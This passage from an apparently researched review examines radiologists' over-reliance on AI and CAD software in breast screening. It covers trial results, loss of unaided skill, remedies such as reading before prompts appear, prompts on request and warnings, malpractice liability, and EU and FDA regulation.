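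The recall rates fit that explanation less well. Eisemann and colleagues suggested that normal tags might make readers less likely to recall healthy women. In their raw counts, however, radiologists recalled 12.3 per 1,000 normal-tagged women in the AI group and 10.8 per 1,000 in the control group. If the tag had reassured radiologists, recalls should have fallen along with cancer detections. Perhaps they searched these cases less well without becoming more reluctant to recall. Radiologists who noticed something in a normal-tagged case may also have switched to the other viewer to examine it, which would have moved some cancers to the control group.

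If the 16 cancers were a real loss, it would be small compared with the 204 found after readers accepted alerts, and a programme could reasonably accept that trade-off. The loss would still matter to the women whose cancers were missed, and it could grow if a software update or new X-ray equipment made the AI err more often. The controlled tests with wrong advice remain the better evidence of how readers would respond to those errors.

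### Loss of unaided skill

Short trials cannot show how years of using AI affect readers. Readers who stop searching for cancer unaided may become worse at it, which would make them less able to notice the AI's mistakes or to manage when it is unavailable.

The nearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. In a study published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in Poland compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. Once the doctors had begun using AI for some patients, they found adenomas in a smaller share of those they examined without it.

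This may mean that the doctors had come to depend on the AI, but the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload could have changed between the two periods. It also covered only months, so it cannot show whether the doctors had lost a skill or were only paying less attention when the familiar aid was switched off. The tasks also differ, because a colonoscopist has to steer the camera and decide how thoroughly to inspect each fold of the bowel, whereas a mammogram reader receives finished images. The result is a good reason to look for the same effect in mammography, but it does not indicate how large that effect would be.

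A decline in readers' unaided sensitivity would be much harder to measure in mammography because cancer is so rare. If 20 readers each read 5,000 cases a year, their cases would include about 800 cancers. If their unaided sensitivity fell from 75% to 70%, distinguishing the change from chance would take roughly a year of unaided reading before the fall and another year after it. A programme that has adopted AI no longer collects data on unaided reading.

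MASAI was poorly suited to detecting whether using AI weakens radiologists' unaided reading. Its 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's cases to read, so they continued to practise without AI throughout the trial. If their unaided reading had weakened anyway, they would have found fewer cancers in the control group, and the trial would have overstated AI's benefit. PRAIM has the same problem, since most of its radiologists read cases in both groups. There is no evidence that this happened in either study.

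### National decisions and the next trials

Some programmes have adopted AI without waiting for long-term results. Denmark's Capital Region uses it routinely, and de Vries and colleagues cited reports that it reduced reading there by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5% while finding about one more cancer per 1,000 women. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) endorsed a role for AI-supported reading, largely because of MASAI, but its professional opinion does not bind any national programme.

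The UK has been more cautious. In May 2023 the UK National Screening Committee (2023) invited researchers to apply to lead a prospective evaluation of AI in breast screening. According to Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, De Vries noted after GEMINI that the committee still did not recommend AI for the NHS programme.

A much larger British trial, EDITH, began recruiting in Cambridge in November 2026. It aims to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years and has a budget of £10 million, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* reports that the researchers have tested four AI systems for accuracy and that NHS staff will make all clinical decisions.

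dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer* describes three randomised groups, one with ordinary double reading and two with AI. In the AI groups, one expert will read low-risk cases and two will read high-risk ones. The article has NHS experts sorting the cases by risk, while NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*, citing the BBC, reports that AI will grade the mammograms before people read them in one group and examine them afterwards in the other. If NDTV is right, EDITH could test on a large scale whether it is better for readers to see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own.

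In the United States, the PRISM trial is comparing radiologists reading with and without AI. American radiologists usually read alone, so the trial should measure AI's effect on a single reader more directly than the European trials, which compare AI arrangements with double reading. As of early 2026, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

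EDITH will take longer to produce its most important results. British women attend screening every three years, so if recruitment ends in late 2029 as planned, researchers will not have a complete count of interval cancers until late 2032 at the earliest.

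## Ways to reduce harmful reliance

One way to reduce harmful reliance is to show readers the software's output only after they have formed their own opinion. Other options are to warn readers about the software's mistakes, give them clearer output, let them practise on cases the software gets wrong, or change the legal incentives. Researchers have tested some of these remedies, often on students, and found that they mainly reduce the harm from marks in the wrong place. There is much less evidence that anything helps readers find cancers the software doesn't mark.

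### Reading before the prompts appear

The FDA approved CAD for use after an unaided reading, so the reader can form an opinion before a prompt can influence it. Kunar tested this order in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Twenty students with no mammography training judged 1,000 images in each of two conditions, and 10% of the images contained a cancer.

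The students missed 29% of the cancers when the prompts appeared with the image, but 21% when they searched and answered first, then answered again with the prompts. False alarms did not change significantly. The improvement came from cancers where the only prompt was in the wrong place. On unmarked cancers, the difference could have been due to chance.

The students missed 11% of correctly marked cancers when they searched first, compared with 6% otherwise. Kunar suggested that people who have already given an answer tend to stick to it and dismiss a prompt that contradicts it. The students' second look lasted about half a second on average, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first, so they did not use it to search the image again.

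This loss affects more cancers as software improves. The software in the experiment marked 60% of the cancers correctly. If it marked 90%, a 5-point loss on those cancers would lower overall sensitivity by 4.5 points, and detection of the remaining 10% would have to rise by 45 points to make up for it. The published averages imply a rise of about 15 to 28 points, depending on how Kunar weighted them. With accurate AI, reading first could therefore cause more missed cancers than it prevents, if radiologists dismiss late prompts as readily as the students did. They may dismiss fewer, since the radiologists in PRAIM changed their assessment after about half of the late alerts they saw.

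A programme can go further and show the output only after readers have called a case normal, as the Aberdeen researchers did in GEMINI. The absence of a mark then cannot lead a reader to cancel a recall, because the reader decides before seeing the output. This is the most direct protection against false reassurance, but it cannot prevent a careless first search by someone who expects the software to catch any mistakes. It also takes time, because readers must go back to every case they called normal that the software then flags.

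### Prompts on request

Software can also hide its prompts until the reader asks for them. In a separate experiment, Kunar let students choose whether to see the prompts after giving a first answer. They chose to see them on only 34% of images, and not significantly more often when a cancer was present. They made fewer false alarms than when prompts appeared automatically (17% compared with 30%) but missed more cancers (32% compared with 26%). Someone who has overlooked a cancer has no particular reason to ask for help with that image. The figures are rough because many students answered too quickly to have looked properly, and Kunar discarded 14% of the data.

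In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, Samulski, Hupse and colleagues (2010), a Dutch group, describe a workstation they designed for readers who have noticed something but are unsure what it is. The reader clicks on a suspicious place, and if the software has found something there, it displays an outline and a malignancy score. The reader cannot display all the marks at once, so false prompts elsewhere are less distracting.

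Nine people read 120 old screening cases with and without this system. Forty of the cases had a cancer that screening had missed. The table shows their average sensitivity at false-positive rates of up to 10%. For the last column, the researchers used a formula to combine the reader's score for each reported finding with the software's score.

| Readers | Without CAD | With CAD on request | Scores combined by formula |
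|---|---|---|---|
| Four screening radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The overall improvement across the nine readers was statistically significant, and reading took only about a second longer per case. However, most of the gain came from the non-radiologists, and one of the four radiologists did worse with the system. The radiologists also did slightly worse than the formula, which may mean they gave the software's scores too little weight, though four readers are too few to be sure.

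Hupse's group later compared CAD on request with ordinary prompts, using 12 readers and 200 cases. Their measure of accuracy rose from 0.57 without CAD to 0.62 with CAD on request, but ordinary prompts did not change it. Kunar pointed out that cancer was common in this set and readers saw some images more than once.

The main drawback is that CAD on request cannot alert radiologists to a spot they overlook. In the first Dutch experiment, the radiologists left an average of 6.5 of the software's 41 correct marks undiscovered and did not report the cancers there. A click that brings up nothing may also be more reassuring than an image without prompts, because the reader has used the software to check that exact spot. The software missed 7 of the 40 cancers, but Samulski and colleagues did not report readers' results for those cancers separately.

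A less drastic change would be to stop the software from prompting features that the reader has already marked. Alberdi and colleagues suggested this in 2005 as a way to reduce readers' mental load, but did not test it. Readers would have to record their findings before the prompts appeared, which takes time.

### Warnings about the software's mistakes

Warnings take almost no effort to give. Kunar and Watson tested them in three experiments with 40 students each. In each experiment, half the students read about the benefits of CAD and the other half read about its failings.

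In the first experiment, warning that prompts were likely to cause a miss "if incorrectly used" made no difference. In the second, students were warned that prompts were often incorrect and that they had to ignore them. When half of the images contained a cancer, the warned students missed fewer of the cancers that had a prompt in the wrong place and made fewer false alarms on normal images with prompts. In the third experiment, only a tenth of the images contained a cancer, and the same warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

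The strong warning did not significantly affect how many correctly marked cancers the students missed, even though they had been told to ignore the prompts. It also did not significantly improve detection of unmarked cancers in either experiment.

These results may exaggerate what a warning can do. In the second and third experiments, the comparison group was told to use the prompts and no group had neutral instructions, so part of the difference may come from encouraging the comparison group. A clinic also cannot buy a tool and tell its radiologists to ignore it. A more realistic warning would tell them which kinds of cancer the software tends to miss, but Kunar and Watson did not test such a warning.

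### Probabilities and explanations

Makers could tell radiologists how often the software is right, but radiologists may not know how to interpret the numbers. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022), 28 radiologists estimated the chance of cancer in mammograms they could not see. They knew how common cancer was, how often a hypothetical CAD system flagged cancers and normal cases, and whether it had flagged each mammogram.

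Suppose 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, and the system flags 95% of cancers and 5% of normal cases. Of every 1,000 women screened, it would flag about 5 with cancer and 50 without, so the chance of cancer is about 9% after a flag and about 1 in 3,800 without one.

Across all the combinations the researchers tried, the radiologists' estimates were on average 30 percentage points too high. Their estimates depended little on how common cancer was. They overestimated the risk even when the system caught every cancer and had not flagged the case, which meant the risk was zero.

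The opposite happens when radiologists read mammograms, where a missing prompt seems to reassure them too much. Poor arithmetic is therefore unlikely to explain why they miss unmarked cancers, and teaching them probability may not help. But the task was artificial, each radiologist spent only a few minutes on it, and only three specialised in mammography.

Alberdi and colleagues proposed giving readers a simple rule for roughly how much weight to give a missing prompt. Such a rule would multiply the odds of cancer by the share of cancers the software leaves unmarked, divided by the share of harmless areas it leaves unmarked. If these shares are 10% and 33%, the multiplier is 0.3, and a reader who had put the chance of cancer at 1 in 5 should lower it to about 1 in 14. In dense tissue, where the software might leave 40% of cancers and 60% of harmless areas unmarked, the multiplier would be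 0.67 and the chance would fall only to 1 in 7.

The reader might reasonably dismiss the first finding but should probably recall the woman with the second. A single rule for all cases would therefore be dangerous, and CAD makers would have to publish separate figures for different kinds of finding. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers could apply a rule like this at normal reading speed.

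Explanations are meant to keep readers from rejecting correct prompts or accepting false ones. The HTA readers had wanted to explain the prompts, so Alberdi and colleagues suggested that software could provide explanations on demand. They warned, however, that unreliable explanations might cause problems of their own.

Evidence that heatmaps and other image-based explanations reduce harmful reliance is mixed. Heatmaps seemed to protect radiologists in Pesapane's experiment, but the session with heatmaps always came last, so practice may have helped. Radiologists in Dratsch's study also had a heatmap, but wrong suggestions still misled them. Outside mammography, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave American clinicians a deliberately biased AI model for diagnosing hospital patients and found that image-based explanations did not significantly reduce the harm it did.

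An explanation or a confidence score could increase reliance by making a wrong suggestion look well founded. Explanations of marks also don't cover the cancers that the software misses, because it doesn't mark them.

### Practice on cases the software gets wrong

Readers seldom find out about a cancer that they and the software both missed. Alberdi and colleagues proposed tuning software to catch the cancers readers miss, and adding fictitious cases with incorrect CAD output to readers' normal work. The fictitious cases would be rare, but frequent enough to remind readers what kinds of mistake the software makes. Adding them is one of the few proposals aimed directly at unmarked cancers, but the researchers did not test it. Evans's group has already inserted known cancers into clinical reading, but to measure misses, not prevent them.

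At the rates in the earlier illustration, a radiologist who reads 5,000 cases a year would see about 1,650 unmarked normal cases and 4 unmarked cancers. Adding just ten fictitious unmarked cancers would raise the chance of cancer in an unmarked case from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 120. Because of the prevalence effect, the radiologist would probably search unmarked cases more carefully.

The same change would also lead to more recalls of healthy women. In the HTA trial, some healthy women avoided a recall because the software did not prompt, and a radiologist who no longer found missing prompts reassuring would recall some of them. The programme would also have to make the fictitious cases look real, with earlier mammograms where a reader would expect them, and tell readers the answer soon afterwards. Ten cases would be too few to grade a reader, because one who finds 60% of such cancers in the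 long run could easily score anywhere from 3 to 9 out of 10.

A simpler approach would be to teach health professionals when CAD is likely to be wrong, as Kunar and Watson recommended. They thought trainees might benefit most, because Hupse's group had found that experienced readers relied less on prompts. All the second readers in Sossavi's experiment saw a summary of the AI's common failures, so the experiment cannot show whether the summary helped.

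Programmes could also track how often their readers detect the cancers that the software misses. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year, 800 of them have cancer, and the AI misses 200. If readers' detection of those 200 fell from 50% to 40%, comparing two years would just about distinguish the fall from chance. A single reader with 5,000 cases a year would see only about 10 such cancers annually and would need 20 years to see 200. The results would arrive late, because many of these cancers are found only as interval cancers.

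As a quicker check, the software could record how often each reader cancels a recall when no mark appears. These records would not reveal a careless first search, and readers might object to the surveillance. Such tracking is plausible, but on its own it would detect harmful reliance rather than reduce it.

### Fear of being sued

Radiologists may also follow AI because they fear a lawsuit if they disagree with it. Michael Bernstein's group asked more than 1,300 people to judge hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), participants considered the radiologist more culpable if AI had found the abnormality. Bernstein warned that such a radiologist could be worse off than one who had used no AI.

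Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes related work in which mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI than if the two had disagreed. Telling jurors the AI's error rate also made radiologists seem less liable.

Jurors like these would give radiologists who want to avoid lawsuits a reason to recall everyone the AI flags and to worry less about anyone it does not. In the London experiment by Warren and colleagues, arbitrators who overruled the AI were usually right. But in practice, the few women who did have cancer might have grounds to sue, while the many who avoided a needless recall would probably never know it.

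Bernstein's group then tested whether radiologists could lower their malpractice risk by working differently. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 282 people read about a hypothetical malpractice case. The radiologist's conclusion was equally wrong in both versions of the case, but nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan once, compared with 53% after reading it twice.

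The researchers argued that a second reading should "theoretically" also reduce automation bias, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* But they measured jurors' opinions rather than radiologists' accuracy. Bernstein acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026), a health-care journal, that reading twice takes longer. It is also unknown whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too, according to AJMC's report on the study.

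Mock jurors' verdicts may not predict what courts decide or what radiologists do. The systematic review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* describes the law on who is responsible for AI errors as still ambiguous. In some countries, court-appointed experts decide liability instead of jurors. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether the American pattern extends to these experts, reported in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*.

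Fear of lawsuits is common. *Radiologist burnout* reports that more than 52% of respondents to a survey of breast imaging specialists named lawsuits as a source of stress. It adds that some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images. Such records would preserve evidence of every disagreement between the radiologist and the software. Experience may reduce the fear. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software, some radiologists were at first wary of disagreeing with the software but soon became comfortable overriding it.

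### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices.

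Awareness may not change behaviour much. Kunar and Watson's mild warning had no effect, and a maker could probably meet the requirement with a notice no stronger than that. Hospital staff may also not know the duty exists. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, a 2026 survey of 109 people at one Romanian centre, found that 24.8% were familiar with the AI Act, compared with 67.9% for the EU's data protection law.

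In the United States, the FDA expects makers of software that marks and rates suspicious findings to show that readers perform better with it than without it. Its guidance on testing detection software, updated in 2022, describes studies in which several readers judge the same cases with and without the software. This standard rules out tools that make the average reader worse, but readers can improve on average and still miss more of the cancers that the software fails to mark.

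Regulators could ask for readers' results on cancers the software missed, reported separately from the average. If software misses 10% of cancers, an ordinary test set would need 500 cancers to include 50 that it missed, which would make the study expensive. Makers could instead select missed cancers deliberately, as the DIRC researchers and Taib's group did.
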